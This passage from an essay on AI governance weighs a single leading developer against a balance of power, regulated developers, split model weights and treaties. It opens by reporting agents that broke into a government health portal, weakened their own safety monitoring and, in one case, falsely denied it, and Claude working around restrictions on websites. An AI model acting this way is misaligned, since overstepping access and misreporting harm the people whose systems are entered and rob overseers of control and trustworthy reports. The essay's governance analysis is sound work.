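More cases came out in the autumn, and by mid-October OpenAI had published 19, Fortune reported. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one from June, in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal. The government didn't hear about it until September. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

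Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

A central operator could make that response with one decision, which covered every evaluation in the company. No one could have decided for thousands of people running their own agents, many of whom would never have noticed or reported an incident. But the central operators were slow to tell the people affected, and outsiders relied on them for most of their information. A company that was months ahead and trying to keep its work secret would have even more reason to stay quiet.

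### Safety in numbers

The technologist Ramez Naam considers concentration of power the greatest risk. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues for spreading AI's capabilities widely, a view that comes partly from his family's experience of dictatorship in Egypt. He also argues that the people who defend critical infrastructure need broad access to AI, and that leading AI is not a natural monopoly (a business in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could).

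If Naam is right that no company can stay far ahead, a dictator will find it harder to rule through AI, but a careful company will also find it harder to build the lead that Plan C needs. Open-weight developers have so far stayed within a few months of the leaders, which supports his claim. His point about infrastructure fits the experience of water companies and small hospitals that had to wait for Project Glasswing, although they needed access to a model rather than its weights.

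Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who has also worked at OpenAI, makes a related argument that if many people and institutions have capable AI, they can restrain any one person or system that tries to dominate the rest. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, objects that competition makes a catastrophe more likely because rivals hurry and skip precautions. He also objects that supporters of a good balance of power need to explain how the world would reach it.

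The second objection is harder to answer than it looks, because a balance that exists today could disappear as progress speeds up. Suppose one developer is three months behind another and AI's capability, on some scale, doubles every six months. The leader's AI is then about 1.4 times as capable. If AI starts to speed up its own development until capability doubles every month, the same three-month gap makes the leader's AI eight times as capable, and the follower may no longer be able to restrain the leader.

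Sharp acceleration therefore undermines a balance of power and makes a lead more valuable, which is a reason to take Plan C seriously. But a lead is also most dangerous in the wrong hands during such acceleration. Slowing down would help whether one favours a single leader or a balance of power, because it would give a careful leader more months to work on alignment and everyone else a better chance of keeping up.

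### Between one developer and everyone

**Several regulated developers.** The law could allow a handful of companies to build the strongest AI and hold them all to the same rules. Amodei (November 2026) proposed principles for such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a general slowdown in developing the most advanced AI.

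The evaluators would have access similar to employees', so they could learn of an escaped agent without waiting for the company to announce it. They might also notice an executive who was giving a model secret loyalties. A common speed limit would help with the problem of companies A and B, because neither would have to trust the other's promise to slow down. The companies would remain separate, so each could still compete with the others and report their failures.

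This arrangement has two main weaknesses. A national law can't bind foreign developers, so if America set a strict limit, companies elsewhere would gradually take the lead unless China adopted something similar. The regulator could also become a single point of control, because all the companies would depend on its permission. Evaluators who answer to several independent institutions would reduce that risk, but they would also create more ways for secrets to leak.

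**Shared control of weights.** Several countries could instead each hold part of one model, as in Buterin's sandbox. The best design depends on whether theft or obstruction is the greater danger. Suppose five countries each hold a part, and running the model requires all five. If a thief has an independent 10% chance of getting each part, the chance of getting them all is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But if each country also has an independent 10% chance of refusing to cooperate, there is a 41% chance that at least one will refuse and nobody will be able to use the model.

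If the countries store overlapping parts, so that any three of the five can run the model, at least three must refuse to block it. The chance of obstruction falls to about 0.9%, but the chance that a thief gets enough parts rises to the same figure. Three governments could also combine against the other two. Requiring four countries would be a compromise, with about an 8% chance of obstruction and a 0.05% chance of theft.

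These figures assume that nobody ever had a complete copy. An ordinary developer has a complete copy when training ends, and the other countries would have to trust it to delete every copy. Pluralis's method of training a model in pieces that never fit together for long might avoid this, but so far Pluralis itself has kept every piece. Splitting the weights among distant countries would also slow the model down, which would tempt its owners to keep a faster version.

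A single project could build AGI and then let everyone use it through its servers, without publishing the weights. This is the most hopeful reading of Plan C's final step. It would preserve monitoring and correction while bringing people new medicines and other benefits, but the project could cut off anyone's access at will.

An international treaty could make access a right, with a court to hear complaints and penalties for withdrawing service from a country without good cause. That would meet Buterin's demand for an enforceable claim if the court could enforce its rulings. The parties would have to sign the treaty and put some of the computers and money under shared control before the project pulled ahead, because afterwards the people who most needed the court's protection would have little to bargain with.
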